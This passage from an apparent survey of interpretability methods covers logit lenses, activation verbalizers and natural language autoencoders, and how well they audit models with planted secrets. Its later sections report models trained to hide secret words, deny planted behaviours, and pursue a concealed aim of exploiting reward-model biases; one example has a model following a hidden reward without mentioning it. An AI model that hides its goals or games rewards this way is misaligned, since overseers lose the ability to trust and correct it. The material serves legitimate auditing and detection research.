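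To test whether these states carry intermediate conclusions, they used prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions (from 3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 3, for example) and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

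Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new intermediate concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is better evidence than the Dallas graph that the finding generalizes, though the researchers chose prompts with a known intermediate concept.

They also tested another explanation, that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8". If so, swapping the intermediate concepts and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. The concept swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it works out the answer. This evidence also makes the two-step reading of the Dallas result more plausible, though it comes from other prompts and later models.

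Another experiment tested whether the model's answer depends mainly on the verbalizable part of a state. The researchers used a different method to find a direction for each intermediate concept, then split each direction into a verbalizable part and a remainder. Swapping the verbalizable part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials on 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder, which carried most of the variation, changed it as expected in only 28%. When they also kept the verbalizable part from changing later in the computation, the remainder's rate fell to 6%.

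The lens can show longer chains too. While Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

### What happens outside the verbalizable states

Much of a model's computation does not depend on these states. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both cases, so an auditor relying on the lens alone would have listed it as a reason for both outputs.

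The lens doesn't show some of the information a model uses. For example, a model can continue a text with regular line breaks, which requires tracking the length of each line, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared, and changing them changed its answer.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest verbalizable directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Doing this over a wide enough range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but hardly changed performance on multiple-choice questions or on judging a text's sentiment. According to Anthropic's summary, the model does not need these states for most of what it does, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar.

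This division could hide the influence an auditor most wants to find. If the haulage model has learned to predict delays for drivers with foreign surnames, that association may operate automatically, like the line breaks, and never appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues raise a similar concern about harmful behaviour that training has reinforced until it no longer depends on the verbalizable states.

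The lens also produces only a list of single tokens, so it doesn't show how the concepts combine into propositions. A concept whose name takes several tokens may appear in pieces or not at all. At some layers the tokens make no sense to a reader. Models trained to describe activations in sentences aren't limited to single tokens, but they are more likely to make things up.

### The Dallas trace as a reason log

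The two-step account of the Dallas answer has five lines when written as a reason log. The last two columns give the evidence from the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Line | Statement | Source | Rests on | Evidence for the statement | Evidence for the links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question asks for a capital. | input | | Good. Suppressing "say a capital" leads to other kinds of answer. | |
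| 2 | Dallas is in Texas. | weights | | Indirect. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. | |
| 3 | The state in question is Texas. | inferred | 1, 2 | Good for the concept "Texas". The rest of the sentence is an interpretation. | None for line 1. Indirect for line 2. |
| 4 | The capital of Texas is Austin. | weights | | Indirect. The model names the right capital for Texas and, after the swap, for California. | |
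| 5 | The answer is Austin. | inferred | 1, 3, 4 | Strong. This is the model's output. | Good for lines 1 and 3. Indirect for line 4. |

The link from line 1 to line 3 should probably be removed. Suppressing the "capital" features left the "Texas" features largely unchanged, so the model seems to identify the state whether or not the question is about its capital. A person writing out the argument might well include this link, because the question as a whole makes Texas relevant.

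Line 3 is a proposition, but the experiment identified only a concept. The "Texas" features could also be active because the text is about Texas. The swap supports the fuller statement because later layers produced the capital of whichever state was represented. Lines 2 and 4 have weaker support because nobody located either fact in the weights. An investigator could test line 2 by editing the model to place Dallas in California. If the model then answered "Sacramento" without anyone changing its activations by hand, this would support both the stored belief and its link to line 3.

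The log has no credences, because a feature's strength is not a probability. It also omits the direct association between Dallas and Austin, which the graph suggests helped produce the answer. This association is difficult to write as a line. "Dallas and Austin often occur together" may be true, but it is a statement about text and gives no reason to think Austin is the capital. An accurate log would have to record the association as an influence on line 5 but not as a premise.

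## Language models trained to describe internal states in words

The Dallas experiments identified an internal state connected with Texas, and a person turned it into the statement "The state in question is Texas." An activation verbalizer is a language model that writes such statements itself, taking another model's activation as input and producing text about it. An auditor therefore doesn't have to label features or list the possible propositions in advance. But the verbalizer can also write a fluent, specific sentence that is false or has no support in the activation, which researchers call confabulation.

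### Asking questions about an activation

The simplest verbalizers need no extra training. Biran and colleagues used one to check whether an activation represented John Lennon. They inserted the activation into a separate prompt that asked for a description.

LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to describe internal states in words. The training data are conversations that include an instruction for how the assistant should behave, such as talking like a pirate. The trainers record activations from a conversation, insert them into a second model, and train that model to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They know the right answers from the instruction.

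Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, applied the method to much more varied data, hoping to produce a model that could answer any question about an activation. They call such a model an activation oracle. A typical input is "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each of the first three question marks is a placeholder for one activation from layer 18 of the examined model. At an early layer of the oracle, the researchers add the inserted activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length as h:

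h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 50), the scaled version is (0, 5), and h′ is (3, 9). The scaling prevents an activation from having a larger effect just because it came from a layer where the numbers are bigger.

The oracle starts as a copy of the examined model and trains on about a million examples of three kinds:

1. Questions about an assistant's instructions, taken from LatentQA.
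2. Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
3. Requests for the words that came just before or after the tokens whose activations the oracle receives.

The third task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as much training data for it as they like. In most comparisons, adding more kinds of tasks improved the results.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that had learned something new in later training, though the oracles had trained only on activations from the original models. In one test, the examined model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word in 21% of trials, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four such tests.

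The oracles also usually guess when they have little to base an answer on, because their training does not teach them to express uncertainty. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle asked to predict a model's answers to arithmetic problems made up numbers regardless of the problem. When the model was about to choose between answers A and B, the oracle predicted its choice with an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

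### Turning an activation into text and back

Like the reporter in the vault, an oracle is trained on questions whose answers the trainers know, so it may fail on other questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, whose main training stage needs no known answers. An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into a code and is trained to reconstruct the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder, the code is English text.

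The method uses two models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer is a full copy of the examined model. It receives an activation in place of one word of a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages describing the activation. The reconstructor is a copy of the examined model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives only the description and estimates the original activation. For the haulage model, the description might mention a delivery question, a river above 4 metres, a closed bridge and an expected delay. The reconstructor would then estimate the numbers in the haulage model's activation from that text.

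If h is the original activation and ĥ the estimate, the loss is the average squared distance between them:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always output h̄ would score 0. If the average squared distance is 0.5 from h̄ and 0.15 from the reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

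When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with plain copies of the examined model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. They therefore first have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read the beginning of a text and summarize what a language model "must be thinking about" at that point. They then train the verbalizer to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

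The verbalizer is first trained on summaries that Opus 4.5 writes without seeing the activation, so those summaries are guesses. At this stage, the verbalizer is closer to a human simulator than to a direct translator. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

The verbalizer then goes through reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from each. Descriptions that lead to better estimates get a higher reward, and training makes similar ones more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the new descriptions. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6).

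The two models could reach the same loss using a code that people couldn't read. In early runs without the warm start, the text sometimes became garbled even as the FVE rose. To discourage such a code and keep the text readable, training lowers the verbalizer's reward by a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which measures how far its next-token probabilities have moved from their values after the warm start.

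### Evidence that the descriptions follow the activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers to check whether descriptions became more informative as the FVE rose. In one, the model read about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked by a black square. The square marked either the right answer every time or a wrong answer every time, and a grader checked whether the descriptions stated which. Scores on the five tests generally rose during training for all three models, though some rose only slightly, such as Opus 4.6's score on a classification test, which went from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests measure progress in training, not whether the descriptions reveal anything new.

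The researchers tested for a hidden code by altering the descriptions and measuring how much the FVE fell. Rewriting the text should break a code that depends on particular words or their order. But shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. Shortening a description to two or three sentences lowered it much more, as expected, because a summary leaves things out. These results are good evidence that the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

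The reconstructor also makes it possible to intervene on a model by editing English. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break between the two, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then did the following:

1. They changed the description so that it fitted a mouse, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese".
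2. They gave the original and edited descriptions to the reconstructor and subtracted the first result from the second.
3. They added this difference, at a chosen strength, to the model's activation at the line break, and let the model finish the couplet.

At high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd or partly incoherent.

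The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the intervention might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this explanation. The user asked for a random odd number, but a formula earlier in the prompt gave a reward for even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of the formula's tag. When they added the resulting difference to that activation, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. The edit did not contain "odd" or any particular number, so the model apparently used the changed information to choose its answer. However, the behaviour depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

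### False details and reliable themes

The description of the couplet also quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt. Verbalizers often make false claims about the input, which an auditor can catch by checking them against the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

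False claims were often close to the truth. One description of a text about Korean historical records was right that the subject was the Joseon dynasty but wrong that the text mentioned a particular set of records from that dynasty. Claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims were also more likely to be true if they appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. So the researchers read descriptions for their themes and trust a detail more when it recurs.

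Repetition of a claim across descriptions is weak evidence that it is true, because the descriptions are not independent. The same verbalizer writes all of them, and neighbouring activations can carry much of the same information, so a systematic mistake would also recur. If the verbalizer tended to add that a bridge is closed when a river is high, it might write "the bridge is closed" at ten tokens in a row.

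A tendency to describe themes rather than details is also a bigger problem in a reason log than in a general audit. "The text concerns a bridge, a river and a delay" gives roughly the same information as a list of active concepts, and it leaves out the details needed to express the proposition.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the claims substantially more accurate by adding a judge, a second language model that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. They used it for 50 rounds of training, after 500 rounds of the usual training on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. When they used the judge throughout training, however, the verbalizer mostly avoided errors by becoming vague. For a passage about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary verbalizer wrongly mentioned Berkeley and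 Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with a judge throughout described an academic event "likely" in a university setting.

The judge could check only claims about the text's content and how the text might continue. It was instructed not to reward or penalize claims about the model's inner state. The error rate on checkable claims could therefore fall while claims such as "the model believes the bridge is closed" remained as unreliable as before.

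### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that accurate reconstruction would not support such claims even if the text contained no errors about the input. A description has to identify an activation well enough for the reconstructor to rebuild it, but it does not have to say what the activation does. They imagine a description whose first clause says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and whose second says that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first clause is enough for the reconstructor, deleting the second does not change the score, and replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose might not either.

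They call the first an identifying clause and the second a characterizing clause. A characterizing clause can earn some reward by moving the reconstruction closer to the original activation. But the reward depends on the resulting reconstruction, so a false clause can score as well as a true one if both produce the same reconstruction.

Measurements by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fit this argument. They deleted claims about the input one at a time and recalculated the reconstruction error. On average, deleting true claims raised the error most, deleting false but related claims raised it less, and deleting unrelated claims raised it least. Šekrst and Geld point out that being near the subject would improve a false claim's score on a measure of closeness but not on a measure of truth. The trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is at best a weak check on any single claim.

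Chalnev independently developed another version of the method, which gave similar evidence. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its descriptions could be used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations, so the descriptions still left out, or got wrong, some of what a probe could read from them.

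A description can also identify an activation by quoting the input. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. This is within the range Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report, but they used a different model, so the figures aren't directly comparable. When Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer the activations from 12 consecutive tokens, its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. They did not find much harm from this in their other tests, but an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that a description captures 70% of a model's reasoning.

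The editing experiments are the best reply to Šekrst and Geld, because they check a description against the model's behaviour instead of the reconstructor's score. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description moved the reconstruction in a direction that changed the model's choice, so the word corresponds to something the model can use. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but say the intervention established it, not the reconstruction score. They add that the changed state might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, since all three would respond to the edit the same way.

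An auditor could narrow this down by also asking the model whether 42 would earn a reward. If the same edit changed that answer too, a mere disposition to produce odd numbers would be a poor explanation. It would still be hard to distinguish a belief about the reward from a representation of what the prompt says about it.

The edits also do not show whether the original description was right. Applying the difference between "mouse" and "rabbit" might push the model towards a mouse even if the activation at the line break had contained no plan for a rabbit. A useful control would apply the same difference at a token where the description mentions neither animal. If it worked equally well there, the edit would show that the reconstructor can produce a "mouse" direction, but not that the verbalizer had found a plan.

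Šekrst and Geld propose using the editing method as a routine check on characterizing clauses. The auditor changes one clause and reconstructs the activation from both versions of the description. If the reconstructions are the same, the score gives the clause no support, and the auditor marks it as unverified. If they differ, the auditor adds the difference to the model's activation and checks whether the model behaves as the edited clause implies. Suppose a description of the haulage model reads "expects a delay because the driver has a foreign surname". The auditor could change the reason to "because it is Friday" and test whether the model's replies start to depend on the day. Published edits have so far changed what a state represents, such as a reward or a rabbit, but not the stated reason for a conclusion.

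### Whether the descriptions add anything to the text

An auditor may learn nothing new from a correct description of a model's internal state. Information about a model is privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested verbalizers on questions from earlier studies, such as which currency is used in a country mentioned in the text. On Llama 3.1 8B, a LatentQA verbalizer was right 64% of the time, and so was the same model when given only the text and the question, without the activations. A verbalizer would pass this test if it recovered the words "United States" from the activation and supplied "dollar" from its own weights, but its answer would not show whether the examined model had that information.

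Li and colleagues trained the examined model on biographies of made-up people but did not train the verbalizer on them, to separate what the two models knew. In the first version of the biographies, people's tastes and origins fitted their names. The second version shuffled these facts among the people, and the third used invented names and attributes. The verbalizer then had to answer questions about a person using the examined model's activations.

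| Biographies | Country, text only | Country, verbalizer | Favourite food, text only | Favourite food, verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts fit the names | 36% | 72% | 13% | 19% |
| Facts shuffled | 2% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Everything invented | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second and third rows suggest that the verbalizer reached 72% in the first row mostly by guessing from the names. With the shuffled biographies, its answers matched the original facts better than the facts the examined model had learned. Li and colleagues also trained the verbalizer on invented biographies that the examined model had never seen. The verbalizer then gave the favourite food stated in those biographies 45% of the time, although the examined model had no information about it.

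The last result should concern the haulage firm, because a verbalizer that starts as a copy of the haulage model also has the rule about the bridge in its weights. Suppose an activation represents only that the river is at 4.3 metres. The verbalizer could infer that the bridge is closed and include this in its description. The auditor would then enter line 3 in the log. The line would be true and follow from the premises, but the verbalizer would have made the inference, not the haulage model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer can in principle add inferences of its own.

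Karvonen and colleagues later got more favourable results when they ran their own version of the test with shuffled biographies. For three open models, their oracles answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained models. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly. The oracles had never seen the biographies, so some of the information in their answers must have come from the activations.

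Bazzani and Mossing found another case in which descriptions were more useful than the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen. The descriptions revealed information that Qwen could not readily report, but an auditor with a stronger model may not have needed them.

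Some of what a verbalizer recovers is earlier text. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* compares an oracle with a language model that was given the same few tokens as text. At predicting the next tokens, the oracle had an F1 score of 0.38 and the language model 0.30. The gap was larger for the preceding tokens, where the oracle scored 0.45 and the language model 0.20. An activation carries information about earlier words, but an auditor can usually read those words directly.

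Subtracting one model's activations from another's can remove what comes from the text both models read. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) described the difference between the activations of a model with a secret word and those of the original model. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models tested. This approach suits an auditor who wants to know what extra training changed, but someone examining a single inference usually has no second model that lacks only that inference.

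The most demanding test for a reason log is whether a description helps predict what the model would have done in other circumstances. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses claims that a particular edit to a prompt changes how often a model behaves in a certain way, such as the claim that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" affects whether the model misstates the function's range. Experiments determine which claims are true. According to Bazzani and Mossing, several methods based on activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better at identifying the true claims than a model that read only the transcript. They got a similar result in their own test, which was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither their improvements to the method nor training beyond the first 100 rounds helped. They suggest that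 activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, an auditor will have to run experiments to find the links in a log.

### A word the oracle learned not to report

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training a verbalizer on the particular model under suspicion can make the verbalizer work worse. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then compared activation oracles trained on activations from the original Qwen, from a copy with a different secret word, or from a copy with the same secret word as the model under examination.

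For the models trained only on the hinting game, the first kind of oracle named the word in 94% of cases and the second in 71%. The third kind, which had trained on a model with the word it was supposed to find, named it in only 35%, though it could often still report other models' secret words. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the word instead of giving hints, but training on the matching model still gave no reliable advantage.

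A probe could still detect the word in the oracle's own activations, so it had not disappeared from the input. Further tests traced the failure to the later stages in which the oracle produces its answer. One possible explanation is that the word was present in every activation during training, whatever the question, so it never helped the oracle choose an answer and the oracle learned to ignore it.

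If something similar happens with an ingrained belief, an auditor could miss what makes a model unusual. Suppose the haulage model's expectation about foreign surnames slightly affects its activations in every conversation. An oracle trained on those activations might learn to ignore this influence and answer "no" when asked whether the surname matters. It would help to also question an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model, from before it acquired the bias. The auditor could also train a probe to check whether the activations contain any information about the surname.

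### One activation and a derivation across many layers

The autoencoders for the Claude models mostly read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. In the bridge case, a single activation near the end might contain the gauge reading, the closed bridge and the expected delay, even if different layers had added them. A verbalizer could list all three in one description. But the activation contains only the sum of what the layers added, which doesn't show whether the delay was computed from the closed bridge or from the fact that it was Friday. If the verbalizer writes "because", it has added a link that the auditor still has to test.

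Other information may be missing from that layer altogether. For some secret words, Bazzani and Mossing found that their verbalizer did better reading an earlier layer than reading layer 24, its training layer. So they built a version that reads 28 layers at once, and it detected more of what the researchers had injected at early layers. However, its text doesn't specify which layer each claim comes from. An auditor who wanted to know whether the network represented the closed bridge before the delay would have to examine the layers separately.

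The Claude verbalizers write about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. To save time, a researcher can average the activations over a stretch of text and have the verbalizer describe the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that this helped with information present throughout the stretch, such as the fact that a model was inventing a result, but diluted information concentrated at one token, as an intermediate conclusion may well be.

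Bazzani and Mossing also tested the method on hidden reasoning. Qwen had to answer mathematics problems without writing any steps, and the verbalizer described the activation just before the answer. A judge decided whether the description mentioned a plausible technique, such as a formula for the roots of a polynomial. Scores improved over the first 100 rounds of training, then fell while reconstruction kept improving. Even a high score would have been weak evidence about Qwen's reasoning, because a verbalizer could name the technique that people usually apply to such problems. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a stricter set-up, with stories and marketplace scenes built from fixed templates, so the researchers know exactly what each activation contains and can check individual claims without a judge. It does not test what the model later does with those contents.

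In one case, descriptions did suggest how a conclusion depended on earlier steps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions at successive tokens quickly led to the hypothesis that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that number instead of the tool's. An attribution graph provided evidence for this link, showing that both numbers contributed to the answer but that the model's own contributed more.

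An auditor could try to test the links in the haulage record by editing only the English description of a middle layer. They would change "the bridge is closed" to "the bridge is open", add the resulting difference to the activation at that layer, and see whether the reply changed to "on time". If the reply did not change, the result would be hard to interpret. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation at the line break with one built from the "mouse" description, Opus 4.6 behaved as before, perhaps because the plan was also present at other layers or tokens. The same replacement worked on Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

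A successful result could also be misleading, because the reconstructor has learned which activations usually go with a description, and an open bridge usually goes with a truck that is on time. The difference it produces might already contain "on time", so the reply would change without any inference from the bridge to the truck. Gurnee and colleagues addressed the same problem in the spider example by comparing the depths at which their swaps took effect. To make the same comparison with edited descriptions, the auditor would need a verbalizer and a reconstructor that work at several depths.

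## Audits of models with hidden or planted knowledge

The haulage firm's auditor may never learn whether the model expects delays for drivers with foreign surnames, so nobody can tell whether a description that mentions surnames is right. Researchers avoid this problem by training in a known answer. They could train a copy of the model to expect such delays and to deny it when asked, then give the copy to an investigator who doesn't know what they planted. They also have to check that the copy acts on this expectation and doesn't admit it when asked.

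### Models that answer wrongly on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this design in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In one task, the model judged whether a sum was right. When the prompt contained "Bob", it learned to accept only results whose first digit was one too high, so it would call 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false.

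The researchers trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the answer the model was trained to give are the same, so the probes might learn to read either one. On Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead.

Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers a probe recovered. In the hardest test, they trained probes on easy questions under Alice's name and tested them on hard questions under Bob's. A probe for Bob's answers had an AUROC of 0.53, a probe for the truth under Alice's name had 0.87, and the best transferred probe had 0.79. The transferred probe therefore recovered roughly three-quarters of the gap, (0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53). Without the increase in difficulty, the best method recovered 89%.

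Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no labels, recovered 54% in the hardest test when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, as its designers intended. The results for labelled probes are encouraging, but the training that taught the models Bob's mistakes also taught them the right answers under Alice's name. This may have made the truth easier to find than in a model that had only learned to give wrong answers.

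### Secrets that a model uses but denies

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) introduced the secret-word models used to test activation oracles. Each model gives hints about a word that appears in neither its training data nor its prompt, so it has to infer the word from example conversations. A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), added two more kinds of secret and tested whether each model used what it had learned.

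| Secret | How the model gets it | Test of whether the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | It infers the word from conversations full of hints. | Asked to hint at any word it likes, it chooses this one. |
| An instruction, such as to reply in Polish | The prompt contains the instruction in Base64, a way of encoding text. | It follows encoded instructions that were not in its training data. |
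| The user's gender | It infers the gender from answers that suit only men or only women. | It answers new questions correctly when the answer depends on gender. |

The investigator was a smaller language model that had been told what kind of secret to look for. The most effective technique was to write the beginning of the audited model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let that model continue. This and a similar technique revealed the encoded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, but worked less well for the secret words.

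The logit lens and sparse features also helped, but less. As a control, the researchers gave the investigator the same kind of information from the original model, which had not been trained on the secret. This generally did not help, so the useful information came from the added training. The exception was the encoded instructions, which the original model could partly decode.

Cywiński and colleagues think the internal methods did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret. In that case, the model's belief about the secret word is stored but not active. A log of active beliefs would be correct to omit it, even though the investigator would fail the test.

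### How the planting method affects the audit

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on a much larger set of models. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in Llama 3.3 70B, and made four versions of the model for each behaviour. Two versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and two from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. Some models only learned to imitate evasive replies, while others were also penalized for confessing.

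The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the examined model and use one additional tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another language model to write many varied openings for the examined model to continue as plain text instead of as an assistant.

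Tools that read or changed activations helped less, and only on some models. For models that had learned from documents and imitated evasive replies, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from demonstrations. Changing activations in a direction meant to make the model more honest lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

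Some tools gave good evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent. The agent used them too little, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. An accurate reason log could fail to help for the same reasons, especially if it had thousands of lines. The agent may also guess a hidden behaviour correctly without learning anything about the model's beliefs, because behaviours such as flattery show up in ordinary replies.

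### A hidden aim behind many habits

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted an aim in a language model, rather than a single fact. They trained the model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when it knew that users would not want this. Reward models are networks that score replies as a person might, and AI companies often use them to train other models. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three teams found the aim, using techniques that included sparse features, prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data.

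Fraser-Taliente and colleagues automated this audit, using a version of the model built on Claude Haiku 3.5. The first stage of its training included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

To succeed, the investigator had to show that the model knew its habits exploited known errors in reward models. Finding that it added chocolate to recipes was not enough. In a reason log, "reward models prefer recipes with chocolate" would be a premise and the chocolate recipe the conclusion, so this test is more relevant to inference than guessing a secret word.

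The investigator was an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no information about the original test. The agent could always talk to the model and, depending on the run, could also search the training data, inspect sparse features or read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that without the training data, agents with the descriptions found the aim 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without them, even when those agents had other interpretability tools.

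The descriptions also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not agents that could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented study. Agents limited to the first stage often found the study almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and did better than agents with all the data. Agents with all the data mostly searched the second stage, where they expected the misalignment to come from.

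In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read descriptions of its activations, and found the behaviour described in one of them as a known bias of reward models. However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the model with the hidden aim, so it had inherited what that model learned from the documents about the study, even though they were not in its own training data. It could therefore have detected only the chocolate recipe in the activations and added the claim about reward models from its own memory. An auditor would still have found the aim, but could not conclude that the model was using that claim when it wrote the recipe.

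One result makes it somewhat less likely that the verbalizers relied only on memory. If they had, reward models would probably have appeared in the descriptions from both verbalizers. They appeared only in those from the verbalizer that read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a related feature. Descriptions from the other, which read a later layer, included individual biases but not reward models. A stronger control would use a verbalizer that started from the ordinary Haiku 3.5.

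### Subtracting the original model

When a secret has been planted in a model, an investigator may have access to the earlier version without it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used this access to have verbalizers describe the difference between the two versions' activations, for 20 secret words in each of four open models.

The secret word showed up most clearly in the tokens before the user's message. These tokens are the same whatever the user asks, so an investigator could find the word without choosing a good question or reading any reply. The researchers also counted how often the verbalizer produced each word for models with other secrets, to check that it wasn't just producing common words. Most words appeared mainly for the matching model, but "book" appeared often for all of them.

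The verbalizers also received extra training that rewarded them for naming the secret word. On secret words left out of this training, the share of descriptions that named the word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B.

The method was less successful with broader changes. For three models that had learned to give bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports, a judge graded from 1 to 5 how well an agent identified what the training had changed. The average grade was 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models, 2.67 with the descriptions, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 3.55 with a simpler method that needs no trained verbalizer. The descriptions usually began with the genre and format of a text and mentioned the bad advice only in passing, so the agent often missed it. The near-chance predictions reported in *Current activation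 oracles are hard to use* also suggest that a verbalizer that can name a planted word may still be a poor guide to what a model will do next.

### Hints and invented records

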